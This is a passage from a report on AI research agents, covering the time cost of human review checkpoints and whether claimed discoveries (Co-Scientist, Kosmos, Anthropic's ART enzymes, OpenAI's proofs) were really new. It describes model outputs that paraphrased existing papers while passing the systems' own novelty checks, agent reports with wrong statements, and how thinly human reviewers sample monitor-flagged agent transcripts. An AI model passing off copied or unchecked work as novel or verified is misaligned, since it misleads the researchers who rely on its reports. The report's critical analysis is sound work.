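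| Wrong analysis | Strong when the reviewer sees a small piece of code or data at a time | Weak unless she repeats the analysis | Missing brain scans counted as negative |
| Unsupported conclusion | Limited, because the conclusion may not exist yet | Strong, if she compares the claim with the data | Kosmos's attempt to rule out a pathway |
| Trivial finding | Can reject a dull question, but not foresee a tiny effect | Strong, if the report gives effect sizes | A 1.2% difference in gene activity |

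Stage review can also catch the last two kinds of error if it includes a stop after the analysis. A person reviewing the work at that point would have noticed the eight identical zeros in AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation test.

Some errors can only be caught at the end of a run. A conclusion that combines twenty analyses can be wrong even if each analysis is sound, and no one can check it until all twenty are complete. Reviewers also can't tell from any single attempt that only the successes from a long series will be reported. A reviewer who approves each step as it arrives is likely to miss both problems unless she keeps a record of the whole run.

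The reviewer of a long report also has to decide what to check. Suppose one statement in five is wrong, which is close to the rate in the Kosmos audit. If she picks ten at random and redoes the work behind them, she has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error, so a small sample can show that the report needs caution. But if a report of 100 statements has a single error that overturns its conclusion, she has only a 10% chance of finding it this way. She would do better to start from the conclusion and work back through the few results it depends on, including how the agent read the original data.

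## What review costs in time

An expert who traces a report's conclusion back to the raw data may need a whole afternoon, and the project may sit idle until she has one free. If she rejects the work, the system also has to do part of it again. A simple formula combines these three costs:

total time = machine time + number of checkpoints × (waiting + review) + rework

Waiting and review times are averages per checkpoint. Rework includes repeated machine time and any further reviews. The formula assumes that the system is idle while it waits, so it overstates the delay for a system that can work on another task.

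### A worked example

Schmidgall and colleagues report how long Agent Laboratory took on each of its seven subtasks. With o1-mini, the total was 3,617 seconds, or about 60 minutes. They don't report how long people spent reviewing in co-pilot mode, so the review and waiting times here are illustrative.

Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes reviewing each subtask and is always ready when the system stops. If she rejects nothing, the project takes 60 + 7 × (0 + 10) + 0 = 130 minutes, more than twice as long as it would without review. With GPT-4o, which needed 19 minutes, the same reviews would make the project more than four times as long. As the system gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the project's time, even if the reviewer works at the same speed.

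Those 70 minutes would add only about 0.2% to a laboratory project's four-week cycle. But if the system also waits half a day for her at each of the seven checkpoints, the delay is three and a half days, or 12.5% of the cycle. Such a laboratory would gain far more from a deputy who can approve work in her absence than from quicker reviews.

The time a rejection adds depends on the subtask. The next table uses the o1-mini times and includes an assumed ten extra minutes for the researcher to review the second attempt.

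| Subtask | Machine time | Cost of one rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 57 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Plan | 52 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Data preparation | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Experiments | 35 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Interpretation | 73 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Report writing | 14 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Report refinement | 21 seconds | 10 minutes |

Rejecting a bad plan immediately takes 11 minutes, nearly all of it the researcher's time. If she notices the flaw only after the experiments, and the system lets her send the work back to the planning stage, it has to repeat the plan, the data preparation and the experiments. That takes 44 minutes of machine time and three more reviews, or 74 minutes in total.

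### Time in real projects

None of the projects discussed here directly measured the delay from human approval by timing the same system on the same tasks with and without approval. Liu and colleagues write that step-by-step oversight "eliminates the efficiency gains of automation", but they counted interventions and did not report review times or run times for their seven schedules.

*Auto-RecSys* (2026) comes closest to measuring the time review takes. It describes a system that tests ideas for improving recommender systems, the software that chooses which items to show a user. A researcher can approve the choice of idea and later the code, or let the system run without either checkpoint. Hands-on work per idea falls from hours or days to minutes with the checkpoints, and falls further without them. *Auto-RecSys* does not compare full cycle times because training a model takes days however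 the run starts. That is a fair reason not to credit the system with faster training, but the paper still does not show how long finished code waits for approval.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project to design neural networks. It estimates that training and queues for computers took about 90% of that time and the agent's own activity the other 10%, or roughly 168 hours. During active phases, a person also spent one or two hours a day watching for failures and getting the agent unstuck, which comes to between 70 and 140 hours if every day was active. Oversight therefore probably delayed the project very little, though it may have taken almost as many hours as the agent's own work. The study does not claim that its method is cheaper than a human researcher.

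Agents also wait for reasons unrelated to approval. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five runs without human research advice took between 6.5 and 11.7 active hours to produce a first draft. In one run, waits caused by model usage limits totaled 6.3 hours. A study that attributed all idle time to review would overstate how much time review takes.

Delay should also be considered together with what reviewers did in that time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice deliberately faulty ones. A four-second approval adds almost no delay, but the reviewer may not have checked the proposal at all.

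### The published speed claims

Developers' speed claims usually compare an AI system with people working unaided, so they are of little use for estimating how much time approval adds. They can also leave out human work that the system still needs.

The 200-fold speed-up attributed to Robin is hard to assess because neither the abstract nor the results of the preprint by Ghareeb and Chang contain the figure, or any human working times from which to calculate it. A large speed-up in reading papers and analysing data is plausible, but Robin depends on people for its experiments. Each phagocytosis test includes an hour of exposure to the drug and three more hours with the glowing particles, and no software can shorten either. If a project needed four weeks at a desk and four weeks at the bench, doing the desk work 200 times faster would make the whole project only about twice as fast.

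The best-known claim for Co-Scientist comes from a test on antimicrobial resistance. According to Google DeepMind, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance. Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the first matched the team's unpublished answer. The decade is recorded, not estimated, but it includes the experiments that confirmed the answer, while the two days cover only the proposal. A laboratory that didn't already know the answer would still have had to test it. According to the essay, the idea would have saved the team years. It might well have spared them some dead ends, but nobody can measure how many.

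The claim that one Kosmos run does about six months of research rests on scientists' estimates. Mitchener and colleagues asked reviewers to read a Kosmos report, list the findings they considered valuable, and imagine that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January. They estimated how long it would take to produce similar findings without AI tools, including time to read, develop ideas and analyse the data. The reviewers may have overestimated the time because they liked the findings, or underestimated it because they already knew which analyses would succeed.

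The question leaves out bench time on both sides, since the data already exist, and the time needed to check the report, which matters because about a fifth of the audited statements were wrong. Six months is about 360 times as long as a 12-hour run. If an expert then spends a week checking the results, the advantage falls to about 24 times. That would still be a very large gain, but the expert's checking would take up most of the remaining time. A separate item on the questionnaire covers how many full-time staff the work would need, and six calendar months for two people is a year of labour. Anyone quoting the six-month figure should specify whether it means calendar time or labour.

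AIssistant helps data scientists write review articles and perspective papers, which argue for a view of a field. Its agents handle successive parts of the research and writing, and a user chooses among their outputs. In *AISSISTANT*, Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues (2025) report from a survey of five expert users that the average time fell by 65.7%, from 99 minutes to 34. Because the figure comes from a survey, it is safer to treat it as the users' estimate than as a timed result.

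Cutting the time from 99 minutes to 34 is useful, but the comparison must cover a smaller task or a rough draft, because 99 minutes is far too short to write a publishable review article from scratch. The quality scores support this reading. In evaluations of 48 papers made with AIssistant, reviews averaged 2.22 out of 6 overall and perspectives averaged 2.31, so a researcher would have a lot of work left after the 34 minutes.

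In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite AIssistant as evidence of time savings "through strategic human oversight". But the survey doesn't compare AIssistant with and without oversight, so the savings could come entirely from the software's drafting.

Users of a similar system estimated smaller time savings. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a tool for systematic literature reviews. Of its participants, 27% thought the tool saved them more than half their time, nearly half put the saving between 25% and 50%, and the rest put it lower. Participants also asked for clearer manual checkpoints, so at least some of them considered the extra review worth the time.

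| System | Claim | Baseline | Who supplied the baseline | Human review counted? | Bench time counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 200 times faster | None in the preprint's abstract or results | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Co-Scientist | Two days against most of a decade | One laboratory's work on the same question | The laboratory, from its own history | No | Only in the decade |
| Kosmos | Six months of research in one run | Time to produce similar findings without AI | Scientists who had read the report | No | No, on either side |
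| AIssistant | 65.7% less time | 99 minutes | Five expert users, in a survey | Probably in part, since users choose outputs as they work | Not applicable |

### Making cycles short enough to interrupt

A researcher can also lose a whole 12-hour run if Kosmos misreads the question in the first hour and nobody notices until the report arrives. *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, published in January 2026, presents Deep Research, a system meant to avoid this by shortening each cycle from hours to minutes. It runs literature searches and data analyses in parallel. A quick literature search takes seconds, and one that reads full papers usually takes one or two minutes.

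After a cycle, the researcher can approve the next tasks, remove some, add data or change the objective. In semi-autonomous mode, the system also pauses if its findings contradict one another or if it is about to start a complex analysis that nobody requested. The second trigger could save a lot of computing time. The paper's argument for such pauses is that small errors accumulate. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%.

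*Rethinking the AI Scientist* does not compare how long the semi-autonomous and autonomous modes take. Its only benchmark tests the data-analysis agent, without a person. A fair comparison would also have to give both modes the same amount of work, because the default limit is five cycles for the semi-autonomous mode and 20 for the autonomous one. The claim of minutes instead of hours therefore describes the system's response time, not the time a researcher needs to finish a project with it.

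Short cycles could even make the total time longer. Twenty five-minute cycles take 100 minutes of machine time, but a ten-minute review after each would bring the total to 300 minutes. But avoiding one wasted 12-hour run would save as much time as 72 such reviews take. Which effect is larger depends on how often the reviews prevent a wasted run, which nobody has measured for Deep Research.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

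Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Automated laboratories may help, but they suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow. Mathematical proofs don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check those written in a formal language such as Lean. Even so, Thang Luong, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the proof-writing system Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

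This argument combines a shortage of laboratory capacity with a shortage of human attention. More robots would relieve the shortage of capacity but could worsen the shortage of attention by producing more results to read.

In a June 2026 passage quoted in *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, Anthropic predicts that people will stop writing code once AI writes it as well as they do. It says that if people then can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

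Going by the Agent Laboratory figures, one copy running autonomously with o1-mini could finish 24 projects a day. Reviewing seven subtasks in each, at ten minutes apiece, would take 28 hours, which is more than three people can do in a normal working day. If the copies keep running and nobody adds reviewers, the queue grows every day. The waiting time per checkpoint is then no longer fixed, and it becomes the largest term in the formula.

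AI companies already limit the time people spend on review by having them look at very little. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from OpenAI's reporting that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding-agent runs received further review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Reading every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. These are checks for problems, not approvals of research, so they don't hold up the work, but people won't see any faults that the monitors miss.

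Reviewers can also save time by trusting the work more, with worse results. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on briefs for clients in which 30% of the drafts were defective. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Shorter review times therefore aren't necessarily an improvement, though the experiment doesn't settle how researchers behave at a checkpoint.

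The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that review also saves time, because a person who rejects a bad idea early prevents a wasted experiment. *Auto-RecSys* makes this point about its own autonomous mode, which may spend days training on weak ideas. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent working on distribution shift had more than 100 hours left when it committed to a paper that its reviewer would reject. A short conversation at that point might have saved most of the run.

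The reply is right for some checkpoints and wrong for others. Leaving aside mistaken rejections, a review saves time on average if

chance of catching a serious fault × time saved by catching it > waiting + review

A ten-minute review with no waiting saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one wasted four-week experiment in about 4,000. If the review adds half a day's wait, it has to prevent one in 55, which still seems achievable for most laboratories. In Agent Laboratory, rejecting a bad plan saves about 43 minutes of data preparation and experiments, so a ten-minute review has to catch a serious fault in nearly one plan in four. A reviewer who looks only at plans for quick computer experiments could easily use more time than she saves, although she might still be worth having if she makes the conclusions more reliable.

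People can also save time by stopping unnecessary checks. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes chip-design research in which agents kept re-examining settled questions and left other ideas unexplored until human researchers stepped in. The study suggests asking whether a check could change the argument or the algorithm. This would be a good test for human checkpoints too, since an approval that can't change anything only adds delay.

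*Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues that the word "bottleneck" casts people as inspectors of finished work, whom a company will naturally want to remove, when they could be guiding the research as it happens. This is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's framing, but guidance also takes attention, and the paper reports that researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents.

A team that wants to remove a checkpoint can first estimate how much evidence it needs. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q consecutive clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were q, the chance of that many clean audits in a row would be only about 5%. For an acceptable rate of 1%, the team needs 300 clean audits of the same kind of task, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

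## Whether the discoveries were new

A reviewer can confirm that an agent's result is correct without learning that someone has already published it. Novelty needs a separate check, which is easy to skip because any result the reviewer hasn't heard of looks new.

Judged novelty means experts or reviewers rate an idea or result as new. Validated novelty requires a result to be absent from earlier work and to have held up in an experiment, a proof or an independent check. Many results meet only one of these two requirements, such as a copied method that works or an original guess that is wrong.

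"New" can also mean different things. Suppose the noise project finds that transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks as the noise grows. This is new to the researcher if she didn't know it, and new to the literature if no earlier paper reports it. Even a result that is new to the literature is important to the field only if it would change what other people build or study.

A result can also be new to the literature but already known to people who haven't published it yet. This distinction is central to two of the best-known cases: a hypothesis from Co-Scientist about how bacteria exchange genes, and an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026.

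### Rating novelty and searching for copies

Gottweis and colleagues describe Co-Scientist's hypotheses as "demonstrably novel", based partly on a blinded evaluation in which experts scored hypotheses from several AI systems on 11 biomedical problems. Co-Scientist received the highest average ratings for novelty and impact. The error bars show "probable errors", which conventionally cover the true value only half the time. The usual 95% intervals would be almost three times as wide, so with 11 problems some of Co-Scientist's lead could be due to chance. The ratings also compare AI systems with one another, so they can't show that an idea is absent from the literature.

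Experts may also rate an idea as new because it is implausible. Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist's hypothesis-reviewing agent needed web search to prevent ideas that seemed novel but made little scientific sense. A person who rates ideas from memory could make the same mistake.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents generated by language models and asked them to look for existing work that resembled each one, rather than rate the ideas. The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper, with a one-to-one match between the methods, or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the people who wrote the original papers. Most of the other documents overlapped with earlier work to some degree, and only a small fraction appeared completely new.

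With only fifty documents, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 13% to 38%. Experts told to look for copying may also see more of it than a neutral reader would, and an author asked whether a document resembles her own paper isn't neutral either. Still, a one-to-one match between two methods is hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. Finding out whether language models copy more than people do would require searching human proposals for copying just as thoroughly.

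The copied documents passed the checks built into the systems that wrote them, and in controlled tests Gupta and Pruthi found plagiarism detectors inadequate for catching copied ideas. Software that looks for shared wording will miss an old method described in new terms, and a language model can easily rename every part of a method.

### Why an ordinary checkpoint would miss a copy

The experts in that study only had to find the source. A reviewer at a hypothesis checkpoint also has to judge whether the idea makes sense, whether the laboratory can afford it, and whether it fits the project. If she has ten minutes, she will probably judge novelty from memory. Suppose 5,000 papers bear on the topic and she knows 250 of them well. If the agent copied one of the 5,000 at random, she has a 5% chance of recognising it. Her chance is better if agents mostly copy famous papers, but she may still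 fail to recognise a famous paper when its ideas are described in new terms.

Later checkpoints do little to catch copied methods. At Paper Pilot's claims gate, for example, the owner checks that each claim has evidence behind it. A paper with a copied method can still pass, because an agent that runs the method honestly will have real measurements to support every claim.

A published method is more likely to work than an untried one, because its inventors fixed its problems before publishing. A person who keeps only the agent's ideas with the best pilot results may therefore be selecting copies of published work without knowing it. The pilot experiments suggested earlier to filter out attractive but useless hypotheses would need to be combined with a literature search.

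The search for earlier work would work better as a separate task, in which a reviewer has to find the closest earlier paper and explain how the new idea differs from it. A reviewer who is only asked whether the idea is novel can more easily answer from a vague impression. A language model could help collect candidate papers, but a specialist would still have to decide whether two methods with different names are the same.

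### The gene-transfer hypothesis

The test of Co-Scientist on bacterial gene transfer concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. They make their own protein shells but use tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and a phage's tail helps determine which bacteria it can enter. José Penadés and his colleagues wanted to know how cf-PICIs had come to exist in many bacterial species. Co-Scientist's first-ranked answer matched the group's unpublished finding that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets them reach more hosts.

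Co-Scientist's hypothesis was new to the published literature but not to the people who asked for it. Gottweis and colleagues accurately describe the result as having "recapitulated" an unpublished discovery. Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa are also co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper, so the people who recognised the match both knew the answer and had a stake in the system's success. This matters more for judging how hard the question was than for judging whether the two answers agree, since anyone can compare the answers.

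*New Scientist* questioned this in 2025, reporting that the group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take phage tails and had given that paper to Co-Scientist. Penadés replied that the pieces of the answer were already public but scattered, and that the system had put them together. On his account, Co-Scientist made a real inference, but the published work was much closer to the answer than "a decade of research in two days" suggests.

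The prompt also contained a hint. Its question was how cf-PICIs exist across species, so the system did not have to discover that they do, and scientists usually have to notice a puzzle themselves before they can solve it. Given that fact and a paper on borrowed tails, an obvious idea is that the tails come from phages with different hosts, though this may seem obvious only in hindsight. A fair test would be to give the same question and papers to microbiologists who don't know the answer, and count how many rank that idea first.

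The test shows that Co-Scientist can reach a correct answer from published findings and a well-chosen question, which could be very useful to a laboratory. But it doesn't show that the system added anything to what the group knew. Testing any of the other four explanations that the group had not considered would be a better way to find out.

Gottweis and colleagues overstate the experimental support in a figure caption, writing that independent laboratory experiments "subsequently verified" all the hypotheses from the three biomedical projects. In the gene transfer project, the experiments came before the hypotheses. In the other two, some of the selected drugs and one of the liver targets failed.

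### New drugs, new uses and new molecules

Most of Co-Scientist's successful leukaemia drugs were only weakly novel. All five drugs in the first laboratory test had some earlier evidence, so the three that worked were not new to the literature. They may still have been new to the oncologists, and a reminder of a neglected drug is useful. KIRA6 is more clearly new because it had no earlier laboratory or clinical data in that disease, though so far it has worked only in cells.

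Gottweis and colleagues also report new drug combinations that worked together against leukaemia cells. The 2,300 approved drugs in their search form more than 2.6 million pairs, and nobody can have tested more than a small fraction of these in leukaemia, so a pair picked at random would almost certainly be new to the literature. The value of the finding therefore depends on whether the combination works better than its drugs do alone, and whether the system finds such pairs more often than a simpler method would.

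The liver project faced a more direct objection. *New Scientist* quoted a researcher outside the project who said that the drugs Co-Scientist had identified were already well known for acting against fibrosis. If he is right, the treatment idea was not new, though testing it in organoids made from human cells may still have added evidence. Gottweis and colleagues claim that the epigenetic targets are new, which is a separate question because an old drug can reveal a new mechanism. But the drug's success doesn't establish that the target is new, and a drug such as vorinostat that affects many genes may not work through the proposed target alone.

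Robin's developers Ghareeb and Chang made a more specific claim in their 2025 preprint, that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. A search could refute this by finding one earlier paper or patent, but it could not fully prove it. Even if the claim is true, the idea was a small step, because ripasudil was already an eye drug and works the same way as the drug that succeeded in Robin's first round. An ophthalmologist who had seen the first-round results could reasonably have suggested it next. The idea's importance is also unclear because of the fourfold disagreement over ripasudil's measured effect.

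Like most engineered proteins, the Virtual Lab's nanobodies are modified versions of known ones. A new sequence is not an achievement by itself, because a nanobody has about 120 amino acids, there are about a trillion ways to change four of them, and most of those variants have never existed. The two successful designs also gained new binding, which is a real result.

Judging results only by whether they are new overrates molecules. A reviewer should also ask how far a result departs from what an earlier researcher would have expected.

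### The enzyme system that two groups found

Anthropic made a larger claim on 23 September, announcing in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in phages with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA, is a bacterial defence system that people turned into a gene-editing tool.

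The agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, generated 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed repeated DNA beside the gene for an enzyme and filed a report for human review, so the human checkpoint came after the search had ended.

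In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Each system combines the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeated units about 200 DNA letters long. During infection by a *Staphylococcus* phage, the array is highly active and appears as separate pieces of RNA. This suggests that the array has a function, but nobody knows what it is.

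Part of the system was already in the literature. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 study in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in a phage called MarsHill, along with a non-coding region beside it. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known, but says that Claude recognised the repeats in that region and connected them with the partner gene. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

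Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by The Irish Times, reports that Mestre found the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says his group identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before the announcement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

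Mestre had also used Claude throughout the work. He gave it a draft of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes, and colleagues uploaded further details. His group had analysed the same public data on phage RNA that Anthropic's agents later used. He worried that a later model had learned from his material.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. The first claim doesn't contradict Mestre, who agrees that his group had not published. The other two claims address his worry, but outsiders can't check them. Mestre says he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he now thinks it more likely that people brought more knowledge and direction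 to the search than "autonomous discovery" implies.

His second explanation deserves more attention than it has received. The Anthropic scientists chose reverse transcriptases and gave the agents five examples. Yoon and colleagues note in their introduction that bacterial reverse transcriptases often occur with a partner protein and non-coding RNA, the same kinds of parts that ART has. If people told the agents to look for such neighbours, they had already described the outline of the discovery. If they asked only for interesting enzymes, the agents did much more. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

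Yoon and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the agents' contribution. They report that session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the repeats, and they link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent therefore probably saw the pattern in the sequence it was reading, although earlier training could have made the model more inclined to treat such a pattern as important.

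One way to test for a leak would be to ask the model, without access to the databases, what lies beside reverse transcriptase genes in these phages. A detailed description of the repeats would be strong evidence of a leak. Failure to describe them would be weaker evidence of independence, because models can use information they can't recite on request. The overlap in data is less suspicious if few experiments have recorded phage RNA during infection, since anyone studying the question would use the same ones.

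A novelty search that covers only journals could also miss the patent filing. Patent applications normally become public about 18 months after filing, so this one was probably available before Anthropic's announcement, though the news reports don't make clear whether it mentions the repeats. Calling a few specialists might have turned up Mestre's work when a database search could not.

ART was new to Anthropic, and its combination of parts was apparently new to the published literature, but at least one group in the field already knew about it. Its importance is unknown. Amodei suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening.

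In the gene-transfer test, an unpublished human result served as evidence that the AI had reasoned well, whereas in this case such a result casts doubt on whether it did. In both cases, an AI system reached an answer that a laboratory already had, and the value of the match as evidence depends on a record of what the system had seen beforehand.

Such records are not new. Ding and colleagues describe Adam, a robot scientist whose discoveries in yeast genetics were reported in 2009, long before today's language models. Systems in Adam's line logged hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form, so a later reader could audit each claim. Anthropic could offer something similar with the transcripts it has, but it would also need to publish the prompts.

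Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that researchers in a later Anthropic project used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the one that forms vaults, barrel-shaped structures in animal cells whose purpose is unknown. They found candidates in bacteria and phages. They were able to purify fifteen of the proteins they made in *E. coli*, and seven assembled into vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, said that earlier work had already hinted at such proteins and that the real advance was showing that the particles form. The idea was therefore less novel than ART, but the laboratory work addressed a clearer question. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to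 Anthropic's resources.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

In biology, scientists can dispute what even a good experiment measured. Ding and colleagues describe a similar dispute over A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds before other scientists questioned how it had identified them. Mathematics has a stronger test in proof checkers such as Lean, which apply the same rules to every proof, however well it is written.

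On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A specialist reviewing an informal proof has to follow the whole argument and look for a gap, which can take weeks. If the proof is formal, she can leave the steps to the checker and concentrate on exactly what statement it has verified.

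The theorem's formal statement is the most important thing for a reviewer to check. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a carelessly translated theorem may be true only because of this convention. The checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A reviewer also has to confirm that the definitions match the usual ones, that the assumptions don't contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction, and that the proof doesn't add an unproved axiom.

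Formal proofs can save referees a lot of time. If refereeing took a week per manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to referee all 722. If every manuscript had a formal proof and each statement took an hour to check, the same person would need about 18 working weeks. These figures are illustrative, and some statements rest on definitions that would take much longer than an hour to read.

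But the checker can't determine whether a theorem is new. Most published mathematics isn't in Lean's library, and the same theorem may appear in another field under a different name. A copied theorem with a valid proof would pass. The checker also can't settle questions of credit. The Irish Times reports that after OpenAI claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematics problem earlier in 2026, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. His concern is the same as Mestre's.

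Some problems, unlike most research questions, have an existing record against which a new result can be compared. AlphaTensor searches for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, using fewer multiplications. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method for two 4-by-4 matrices that needs 47 multiplications, while the previous best needed 49. Ding and colleagues note that the system accepts only algebraically valid answers, so a program can check the method, and anyone can compare 47 with the previous record. People still have to decide whether the improvement is useful.

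A mathematician steers Google's AI co-mathematician while it works, so she can recognise a known result early and change the question before the agents spend days on it. She can also judge whether a correct lemma is useful. But her involvement makes a successful proof harder to attribute, since a short remark from her may have supplied the main idea.

According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, a proof checker or benchmark supports the claim that a candidate satisfies the stated constraints, but not a broader scientific claim. Such tools therefore spare a person at a checkpoint the hardest part of judging correctness, but give almost no help in judging novelty or importance.

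The table below compares the main cases. "New to the literature" refers to published work at the time of the run.

| Case | Kind of novelty | Strongest test | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene transfer (Co-Scientist) | New to the literature, but known to its users | Laboratory experiments before the run | The question, a relevant earlier paper and the comparison with their own answer |
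| First leukaemia drugs (Co-Scientist) | Not new; all had some earlier evidence | Cell tests | Choice of five drugs from thirty |
| KIRA6 for leukaemia (Co-Scientist) | No earlier laboratory or clinical data in this disease | Tests in three cell lines | A novelty rule for choosing among ranked drugs |
| Liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | Claimed for the targets; disputed for the drugs | Human liver organoids | Choice of three targets |
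| Ripasudil (Robin) | Claimed as a new use for a known eye drug | Cell tests, with disagreement over the size of the effect | Doses, test material and analysis instructions |
| Nanobodies (Virtual Lab) | New variants of known molecules | Binding tests | Meeting agendas and laboratory work |
| ART enzymes (Anthropic) | Enzyme known; full system apparently unpublished, but known to a Copenhagen group | RNA data; function unknown | Choice of enzyme family, five examples and laboratory work; exact prompts unpublished |
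| Bacterial vaults (Anthropic) | Earlier work had hinted at them | Seven proteins formed particles | Laboratory work; their share of the search is unclear |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Needs checking for each result | Lean proofs for many, none for the rest | |
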